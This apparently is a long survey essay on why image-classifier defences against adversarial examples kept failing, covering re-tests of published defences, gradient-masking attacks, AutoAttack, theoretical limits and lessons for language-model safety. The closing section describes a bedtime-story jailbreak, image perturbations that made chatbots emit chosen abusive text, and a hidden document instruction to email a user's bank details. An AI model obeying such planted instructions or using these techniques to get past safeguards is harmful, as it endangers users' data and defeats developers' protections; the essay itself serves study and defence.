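By 2017 researchers had made so little progress in classifying altered pictures correctly that some tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than believed even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Against an attacker who did know, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

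One of the ten was a digit classifier with an extra category for altered pictures. It caught 98.5% of attacks computed for an ordinary network. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at this classifier instead, the attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. They could not get accuracy below the claimed level for the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

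Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In a blog post about the same work, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) recalls that he expected to find defences had undeniably improved. Ten of the thirteen papers the group examined included an adaptive attack, but when they re-tested the defences, all thirteen were weaker than reported, and most were no better than a baseline model. The researchers behind twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

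Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences from accepted papers to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period was worthless. But they reported on all thirteen, including those that kept some robustness.

This table gives results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to about 8/255.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | After the re-test |
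|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 55% | 37% |

Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for the model that Mądry and colleagues had trained with adversarial training alone. In the table, four of the five defences built on adversarial training and scored lower than that.

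### How a failed attack can mislead

Most of these mistakes involved gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value, on a scale of 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before it classifies the picture. The standard attack measures how much the loss changes when each value changes slightly. If a value of 0.34 changes slightly, it still rounds to 0.3, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The attack multiplies the gradient by its step size, so it never alters the picture. After 100 steps the model still labels the picture correctly, and the tester counts the model as robust.

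The picture may still be easy to attack. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can raise a pixel value from 0.34 to 0.371. Rounding turns that change into one of 0.1, because 0.34 rounds to 0.3 and 0.371 rounds to 0.4.

Athalye and colleagues find such changes by running the picture through the full defence but computing the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

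Randomness can also mask gradients, because a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. One team at ICLR 2018 resized and padded each picture at random, and said that an attack covering many of the random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Other defences repeat a computation so many times that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

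When an attack fails, the tester sees the same accuracy figure whether no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the search missed one.

Athalye and colleagues therefore listed five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack beats one with many steps.
- An attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
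- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

They warned that the list might not cover every case. But researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022).

### A one-character break

In the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed how badly an evaluation could still go wrong, using a defence published that year at IEEE S&P, a top computer-security conference. The classifier labelled 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but under the attack supplied with the defence's code, it labelled every picture in a sample correctly. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction made the model more accurate, following it in the opposite direction should make it less accurate. Carlini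 changed one character to reverse the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Carlini didn't name the defence in the talk, but the demonstration closely matches an attack on SABRE, which filters noise out of pictures before classifying them. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), the written account of that attack, gives the final accuracy as 4%. The inserted minus sign broke the fourth version of SABRE's code, not the first.

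The first version had failed for a different reason. Its evaluation replaced the filter's gradient with a rough estimate, although the true gradient was available and much more useful to an attacker. Carlini removed the estimate by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

A second version of SABRE then added a rounding step that the paper had not described, and whose gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. Carlini corrected for this and again fooled the CIFAR-10 model every time, though he had trained that model himself with SABRE's code. The attack worked on only 21% of handwritten digits, because the new version turned every pixel fully black or white. A third version rounded the values differently, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy also fell to 0% after a one-line change.

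The original SABRE paper already contained a result that could not be right. It reported about 93% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. With that budget an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The SABRE team replied that this argument was sound in theory but did not guarantee that an attack would find such a change. But turning a picture grey requires no search. The team had measured whether certain attacks failed, not whether adversarial examples exist.

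They also said they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each picture. They had left attacks designed specifically against SABRE for future work.

### Why did authors keep getting it wrong?

As a security researcher, Carlini found these failures puzzling. Anyone who can train a neural network can attack it in much the same way, using gradient descent, which nobody can run on an ordinary compiled program to find its bugs. Checking a defence was therefore easy in principle. Carlini said in the talk that two days were enough to tell whether an image defence worked, yet authors who had months to check kept failing to do so.

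Part of the answer is that checking a defence is easy mainly for experienced attackers like Carlini. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, but no single strategy would have worked on all of them. In the 2020 post, Carlini called proper evaluation difficult, particularly for people who come from machine learning and aren't used to thinking like an attacker. Earlier attack papers had not helped much, because they usually showed only the attack that worked and didn't explain how the researchers had found it.

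Authors also had little reason to try hard to break their own defences. Someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Thorough testing can even make a sound paper look weak. One of the two defences that survived at ICLR 2018 had a reported accuracy of only 16% at half the usual perturbation budget, because its authors had used a strong attack. Thermometer encoding, presented at the same conference, had a reported accuracy of 80% at the full budget.

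Reviewers could not catch every mistake. Carlini estimated that each major machine-learning conference received between 50 and 100 defence papers, more than the few experts could read. Suppose 75 of them were flawed and reviewers wrongly accepted just one flawed paper in 50. The chance that at least one got through would be

1 − 0.98⁷⁵ ≈ 78%

Weak baselines made some new defences look better than they were. The SABRE paper reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on handwritten digits, although the established figure was around 90%. The researchers explained that they had trained the comparison model against a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. They also knew that ME-Net, a similar defence, had already been broken, but compared SABRE with it without saying so.

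In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the lack of progress to "a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers" without rigorous tests or clear criteria. They say this focus encouraged improvised defences that later researchers could not reliably build on. They count more than 50 defences from top conferences that later attacks bypassed, often using methods that already existed when the defence was published.

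These counts are strong evidence that the field published many false claims. To conclude that this is why robustness improved so little, we would also need evidence that better-tested work would have improved it more.

### What AutoAttack changed

Standard tests arrived late. Carlini and colleagues published detailed evaluation guidelines in 2019, six years after the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. Croce and Hein (2020), who wanted a test that needed no tuning, found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that even authors who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong.

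They responded with AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench scores. Two of its four attacks are improved versions of projected gradient descent. Both begin with large steps, halve the step size when progress slows, and resume from the best point found so far. The third is a different gradient-based attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients, so masking gradients doesn't stop it.

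Croce and Hein also fixed a common accidental form of masking. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 5 and the next two classes scores of 3 and 1. Multiplying all the scores by 20 doesn't change any decision. But it makes the network so confident that the gradient of the usual loss becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. One of the new attacks uses a ratio instead. It divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third:

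−(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5

With the multiplied scores, the result is the same:

−(100 − 60) / (100 − 20) = −0.5

When AutoAttack was run on more than 50 models from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. The test then became routine. By 2022 RobustBench listed more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and readers could compare their scores directly.

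AutoAttack still misses some weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues had broken four of the same defences, and AutoAttack only partly broke two that they had broken completely. It also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject altered pictures. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, to be used alongside adaptive attacks. The SABRE paper used it in place of adaptive attacks, and claimed robustness to them because AutoAttack had done no better than projected gradient descent.

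### Did reviewers become too strict?

Eykholt and colleagues argue that the re-tests also did damage. After so many failures, they write, reviewers began to demand nearly perfect defences that would also withstand future attacks, and suspected flaws without evidence. This discouraged authors from improving defences that might have been useful.

Eykholt and colleagues cite two papers that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer called one defence a clever version of gradient masking without describing an attack that would break it. A reviewer of the other paper asked for adaptive tests, which the authors had already run. They asked how to make the tests stronger and got no answer. Eykholt and colleagues also counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023.

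Two rejections are weak evidence, especially as Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether either defence worked. The count of conference papers doesn't show how many defence papers researchers submitted. Reviewers were clearly not strict with everyone, since in the same year ICLR accepted k-winners-take-all, whose designers had deliberately made its gradients useless. Its accuracy fell to almost zero in the re-test.

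Carlini complained in 2020 that conferences were rejecting good papers that claimed protection only against a limited attacker, because reviewers wanted high accuracy in every setting. He thought almost any paper making such a sweeping claim was wrong, and he would have preferred small, sound advances.

If both complaints are right, reviewers favour bold claims but can't check them, so they will accept some bold papers that are wrong and reject some modest ones that are right. Being more sceptical won't solve this unless reviewers also give credit for limited claims. Monitoring for suspicious queries, for example, would score nothing in a test that gives the attacker unlimited attempts on an isolated model.

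Publishing an imperfect defence can also help improve it. Eykholt and colleagues point to AI-Guardian, a flawed defence published at IEEE S&P in 2023, which improved after its developers worked with the people who had broken it. The exchange over SABRE went less well. Its developers first told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of the defence, but later released a version without rounding, which they said was the code used in the original experiments.

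### Can AI systems do the checking?

If experts are scarce, software might do some of their work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether language models could break defences without human help. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working versions from 46 papers and makes the other defences difficult for outsiders to check.

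They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Model | Real research code (51) | Course exercises (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% or 17% (the paper gives both) | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed before it reached the attack. It got 31 of the 51 real defences into a form it could run, and computed usable gradients for 22. It then carried out a single-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written with an outdated version of TensorFlow, a programming library. When gradients were masked, the agent could take steps but never worked out how to correct the direction of those steps.

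The models in this test are several generations old, so 21% is a poor guide to what current agents can do. Even with those models, an attempt cost less than $4 per defence, which authors could easily afford before submitting a paper.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because for any fixed attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This is a good argument against relying on AutoAttack alone, but it applies less to an agent that reads the code of each new defence and writes an attack for it, roughly as human experts do.

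### Would better tests have produced better defences?

Adversarial training is the most direct reason to think faulty evaluation held the field back, because training against a weak attack produces a weak model. "Thermometer Encoding" trained its network against its own weak attack, and the network's accuracy fell to 30% under a stronger one. A better attack would have produced a more accurate score and probably a more robust network.

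Careful re-tests also turned up leads that the original researchers had missed. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's network without the step that masks and reconstructs each picture, they couldn't push its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network would have dropped to about zero. The network had trained only on pictures that ME-Net had masked and rebuilt, never on attacked ones, so that kind of training seemed to add a little robustness, which the headline figure had hidden.

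But most of the evidence suggests that faulty evaluation was not the main obstacle. The re-tests eliminated many rivals to adversarial training, but Mądry and colleagues had published their version in 2017, before the larger re-tests began. Since 2020, researchers have also had a public leaderboard and a common test that takes little compute. If poor testing had been the main obstacle, the record on CIFAR-10 should have risen faster after that, but it rose more slowly.

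This evidence is imperfect because the easiest gains may already have been made by 2020, and many researchers later moved on to language models. RobustBench's rules also favour defences that are easy to test, which may have discouraged work on other ideas. But no defence that survived the better tests has solved the problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of new defences and successful attacks. Adversarial training still holds up, but it scales poorly to large models.

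Carlini's 2022 slides contrasted robustness research with the AES cipher, which NIST, the US standards agency, chose through a public contest. NIST called for entries in 1997, and cryptographers, including rival designers, attacked the fifteen candidates and broke several before NIST chose a winner in 2000. In robustness research, conferences usually accepted a defence before it had faced serious attacks. A similar contest would have spared the field many false claims.

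But the AES contest also ended with several strong candidates, because cryptographers already knew a good deal about building ciphers that resist attack. Testing helped NIST choose among designs that worked. After Athalye and colleagues attacked the defences from ICLR 2018, the best remaining one on CIFAR-10 still failed on more than half of the images. RobustBench has now been running for longer than the AES contest did, and an attacker can still make its best CIFAR-10 model fail on about a quarter of the images.

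## Is the problem hard in principle?

Classifiers may have stayed fragile because no method could have made them robust, or because doing so takes more data or computing power than anyone had. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
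- There is enough data, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Any of these except the last would make the problem hard in principle. Theorists have proved results supporting each, but always for data they define mathematically, so the results explain the record only to the extent that photographs resemble that data.

### Must adversarial examples exist?

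*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats a picture with n colour values, each scaled from 0 to 1, as a point in an n-dimensional cube. If a classifier labels at most half of the cube as cats, its other labels fill at least half. In high dimensions, almost every point in the cube is close to any region that large. So unless pictures of cats are concentrated in a small part of the cube, a small change to nearly any of them can change the classifier's label to something else.

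Let U be the highest density that pictures of cats reach anywhere in the cube, with U = 1 if they are spread evenly. For a random picture of a cat, the chance that the classifier either mislabels it or changes its answer after some ℓ2 change of at most ε is at least

1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, that comes to 99.97%, and no classifier can do better, regardless of training. An ε of 1 is small compared with the cube for CIFAR-10 images, which measures about 55 from corner to corner.

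But pictures spread evenly over the cube are random noise. Suppose instead that every colour value in a picture of a cat stays within one half of its range. U is then 2^3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, while a common test budget is 0.5. The guarantee is also very weak in the ℓ∞ norm. At the usual budget of 8/255, the formula gives a minimum chance of about −4 even for random noise, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter version can help when a class fills very little of the cube, as at least one of ImageNet's thousand categories must.

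Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that larger pictures are harder to defend. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the unavoidable vulnerability stays the same if the attacker's ℓ2 budget grows in step with the picture. A digit enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels has 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the photographs' greater variety.

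*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) concluded that its title question is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm used to measure perturbations, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a later result that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough part of the input space.

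### Does robustness cost accuracy?

A robust classifier might exist but have to give up some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this happens in a simple case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. One feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is very noisy, with an average of η × y for some small η and a standard deviation of 1.

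If d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054, each noisy feature is nearly useless alone, but their average predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, about 0.11, can make the noisy features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. A classifier that relies on their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

Could a cleverer classifier be both accurate and robust? To reach 99% ordinary accuracy it can afford errors on only 1% of inputs. In 5% of inputs the reliable feature is wrong, so the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those right, which means trusting the noisy features over the reliable one. The attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs by reversing the noisy features. The classifier will again trust them, and will be right at most a fifth of the time:

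0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19

More generally, if the reliable feature is correct with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy could reach at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that used only the reliable feature would score 95% on both. More training data would not remove this conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy, because it comes from the data's distribution.

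This fits the accuracy gap on the leaderboards, but the proof assumes that inputs with opposite labels are so close together that the attacker can turn one into a convincing copy of the other.

### How far apart are real pictures?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each picture in four standard datasets to the nearest training picture with a different label. They used the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

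| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training pictures | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They left out a few duplicate or very noisy images from the last two datasets. In every case, the smallest distance is more than twice the budget.

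If pictures with different labels are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be accurate and also resist any change smaller than r by giving each input the label of the nearest class. A picture of a cat, for example, is at least 2r from every picture of a dog. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from the original cat picture and more than r from any dog, so the classifier still labels it "cat". For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the largest change usually allowed in robustness tests.

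Yang and colleagues argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. Mangal and colleagues extend the argument to certified defences, holding that a classifier can in theory be accurate, robust and certifiable with little computation, all at once. They acknowledge that classes that were not far enough apart would create an inherent trade-off.

The measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets, and a larger collection might contain closer pairs. They also compare those pictures only with one another, but an attacker can alter a picture so that people start to see a dog in it, even if it doesn't resemble any dog in the dataset. This problem appeared in later experiments.

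### Why the ideal classifier is hard to learn

The nearest-class classifier requires the distance to every possible picture of a cat, but a real system has only its training pictures. Suppose a new picture of a cat is 0.4 from the nearest training cat and 0.3 from the nearest training dog. These distances are consistent with the classes being separated, but a system that picks the nearest training picture will label the new picture a dog.

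Trained networks fail in a similar way. In one of Yang's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training produced a network that was right on about 93% of attacked training pictures but only 44% of attacked test pictures. Yang and colleagues suggested adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Adding it to another robust training method cut the gap between training and test accuracy on attacked pictures from 43 points to 26. But test accuracy rose by less than 4 points, so the gap shrank mostly because the network did worse on the training pictures.

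### How much more data does robustness need?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied the shortage of examples in a model with two overlapping clouds of points, one for each label. Each point has d values. The clouds have opposite centres, and every value has random noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4). They proved that one labelled example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. For robustness to ℓ∞ changes of size ε, up to a quarter, the number of examples has to grow roughly as

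n ≈ C × ε² × √d

where C is an unspecified constant. With fewer examples, by a factor of about log d, every learning method has a robust error rate close to one half, which is no better than guessing.

A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Because C is unknown, √d shows only how the number of examples required scales with d. For the same ε, a classifier for ImageNet pictures with 150,528 values would need about seven times as many examples as one for CIFAR-10.

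Suppose each example has 3,072 values, and each value averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 4.5. A learner that has one labeled example, and classifies new ones by whether they point in roughly the same direction as that one, is right about 99.5% of the time. If an attacker can shift each value by 0.25, accuracy falls to about 58%. The labeled example gives weak evidence of how each value relates to the label, and this evidence adds up over 3,072 values. But the attacker can shift every value against the learner's guess, including the many guesses that reflect only noise. Averaging five labeled examples removes much of the noise and raises accuracy under attack to about 99.8%.

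CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the theorem doesn't show that it is too small. Photographs also vary in far more complicated ways than the theorem's two clouds of noise. Experiments give better evidence of a data shortage. Schmidt and colleagues report a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training pictures even under attack but scored only 47% on attacked test pictures. On house numbers, where they had more than 600,000 training pictures, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Later models improved when trained on synthetic pictures, which also suggests that a lack of data was part of the problem.

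The extra data is not always necessary. If every value is +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding to the nearer of the two. One example is then enough for robustness too. Handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed. The same step made no significant difference on the photographs in CIFAR-10. This helps explain why researchers learned so little about photographs from early successes on digits.

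Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data is the main obstacle. They proved that if at least one classifier in a known set is robust, the number of examples needed to find a robust one grows only with the logarithm of the set's size, so squaring the size doubles the data required. But the proof relies on testing every classifier in the set, which could take impractically long.

### How much computation?

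Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task where computation is the obstacle to robustness. A simple linear classifier can learn the task quickly, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier. But they proved that a large family of algorithms would need exponentially more steps to find a robust classifier as the dimension of the data grows.

The family consists of algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, such as the average gradient of the loss. It includes the usual way of training neural networks. In the constructed task, the information that a robust classifier needs lies in a few random directions, where the data's averages almost exactly match those of ordinary noise. Even from extremely precise averages, an algorithm in this family learns very little about which directions those are.

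The result proves that learning a robust model can be exponentially harder than learning an accurate one. It doesn't show that the robust features in photographs are this hard to learn, and there is some reason to doubt that they are, because people can recognise the altered pictures.

Checking a network's robustness is also hard. Most networks are built from units that either pass a number on or replace it with zero. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of these two states, and a complete check may have to rule out an adversarial example in each. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a program that avoids examining many of these combinations, and tests it on networks for a system that prevents aircraft collisions. Mangal and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They cite checks on a small robust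 network that took up to five minutes per picture and finished on only about 80% of them.

This limit applies to proofs about arbitrary networks, and designers can avoid it by building networks that are easy to check, as in Lipschitz systems. The same theorem implies that finding adversarial examples is hard in the worst case. Attackers still find them, usually in a few steps of gradient descent, so worst-case hardness is a poor guide to the networks people train.

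### Are the networks too small?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smooth networks, those with a small Lipschitz constant K, have to be large. If a network with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy examples of dimension d more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out logarithms and a factor for how closely it fits,

K ≥ √(nd / p)

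To keep K near 1, the network needs about nd parameters, d times as many as it needs merely to fit the data.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. When the dimension d is high, a smooth function with Lipschitz constant K gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/K²). With N functions to choose from, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so a fit is plausible only if p is at least roughly nd/K². This means K must be at least roughly √(nd/p).

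For the original CIFAR-10 training set, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Researchers have trained networks with more parameters than that, and they are still fragile, so size alone isn't enough. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume that pictures vary in only about a hundredth as many dimensions as they have colour values, and estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness in 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion. The Lipschitz networks from 2026, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, are still well below the estimate.

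Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The theorem assumes noisy labels and a network that fits some of the noise, so it might not apply if training is stopped earlier. It also assumes isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant on high-dimensional data.

Later work has relaxed several assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry and covers every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) allows more varied data, networks with several outputs and examples that are not independent. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension to the losses used in classification. It also cites a bound for any data of limited range, but this bound grows only as n^(1/d). For n = 50,000 pictures and d = 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so without further assumptions about the data,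 adding pictures hardly raises the minimum K.

### What happens when researchers scale up?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far size, data and computation can go. They used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted curves to the results. The main one has the form

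loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the results. Larger networks shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second. E is what remains however large both become, and it depends on the quality of the synthetic pictures.

Even with perfect synthetic pictures, the curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for the paper's best model, which has the current record of 73.7%.

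Some of the slow progress was avoidable, because earlier researchers had wasted computation on networks that the curves showed were too large for their data. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters scored about a point higher than the previous best, which had 267 million.

To see why accuracy might stop at 90%, three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They got about 64% right on average. If people would recognise all 7,371 pictures that the model got right, they would score 90.5% overall. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or, in 39% of those cases, had made most of the people see the same wrong object as the model. Without the invalid pictures, the model's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

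These altered pictures complicate the argument from separation. All of them are within 8/255 of an original, and the nearest CIFAR-10 picture with another label is more than six times that distance away. Yang's ideal classifier would still call an altered horse a horse, and the benchmark would mark it correct, even when most people saw something else. A score of 100% is therefore possible in theory but may not be desirable. Part of the gap between 73.7% and 100% is due to a fault in the benchmark.

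The 90% ceiling is less certain than the existence of invalid pictures. The main curve includes a minimum loss, so it has to level off. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve with no minimum. For one of the sources of synthetic pictures they actually used, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, below the minimum of 0.55 or 0.56 in the other curves for that source. The experiments stop several orders of magnitude short of that scale, so they can't show which curve is right. The human score adds some support for a ceiling, but it comes from only three people, and the attacks were designed to fool a network.

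*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in parameters cut the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. That average covers random noise, masks and pictures in unusual styles, but no worst-case search within an ℓp ball, so the result neither confirms nor overturns the ceiling.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for a geometric reason why current networks are fragile. They adjusted random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. If the images a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog is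 close to one of them. Across 18 networks, classes occupied fewer dimensions in the more robust ones, but even in the best they occupied far more than real photographs do.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because people also recognise photographs with mild noise, which vary in every dimension. The correlation also doesn't show that reducing the dimensions would make a network robust. But Salvatore and colleagues identified a property of trained networks that a different method might change.

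### Hard in principle, or for present methods?

The theorems show that robustness can require more data, larger networks, less ordinary accuracy or impractical amounts of computation, but none shows that photographs meet the conditions that make failure unavoidable. For CIFAR-10, the best evidence is that present methods are reaching their limits well before any limit theorists have established for real pictures. Adversarial training needs enormous amounts of computation to get closer to 90%, and nobody has shown that every other method would need as much.

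An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, described by Bubeck and colleagues, shows that neural networks can lack robustness even when the task itself is easy. The networks learned to tell whether a point lay on the smaller or the larger of two spheres with the same centre. Most points had adversarial examples nearby, although a rule that measures the distance from the centre solves the task robustly.

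Nobody knows a rule like that for photographs, so researchers can't distinguish Bubeck's fourth possibility, that the right algorithm is still missing, from the computational one. If a robust classifier exists but would take too long to find by any practical method, they would see much the same results as if they had overlooked a good algorithm.

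## What advice do these researchers give to language-model safety?

Robustness researchers' advice to people working on language models depends on why they think image classifiers are still fragile. Those who think the problem was too hard suggest choosing a different one. Researchers who blame careless testing ask for problems whose results outsiders can check, and those who think the field ignored real attackers want to start by considering those attackers. Researchers who see slow but real progress have less reason to change course. These positions overlap, and Carlini has argued for several of them.

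### Choosing a different problem

Carlini gave the bluntest advice in the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, to an audience working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Carlini pointed out that a chatbot will refuse a plain request for a napalm recipe, but may comply if the user claims that their mother used to read it to them at bedtime. The model looks aligned in ordinary use, but its developers need it to be aligned in the worst case. Image classifiers had shown the same gap between ordinary and worst-case behavior for ten years.

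Carlini therefore told the audience not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-examples problem, because then "you're going to lose". One problem contains another in this sense if solving the first would also solve the second. Suppose a chatbot accepts pictures, and its developer promises that no input will make it explain how to build a bomb. To keep that promise, the developer would have to make the chatbot withstand every small change to every picture, which nobody has achieved even for a classifier with ten categories.

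In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used projected gradient descent to alter the pictures given to four early open chatbots. Every attempt on all four made the chatbot produce the abusive text they had chosen.

In the talk, Carlini said there were many ways to avoid such problems but didn't describe any. He gave some in a later guest lecture at Harvard, which the student Ege Cakar summarised online. Suppose an assistant reads a document in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to email the user's bank details to a stranger. The developer can give the document to a model that has no permission to send email, and keep it away from the model that does. The model that reads the document may still be fooled, but it can't send the details. Carlini's other example was a hospital that never releases a model trained on patients' records,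 so that nobody can extract the records from it.

Both solutions work by giving something up. An assistant that can't act on what it reads is less useful, and the hospital has no model to share.

### Is text easier to defend than pictures?

After the 2024 talk, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave suggested to Carlini that text might be easier to defend because it is discrete. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Carlini agreed that this might make things "a lot easier". A picture can have a million continuous values, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each drawn from about a hundred thousand tokens. But Carlini worried that a defence for text would be much harder to check, and said probably nobody in the world knew how to do it reliably.

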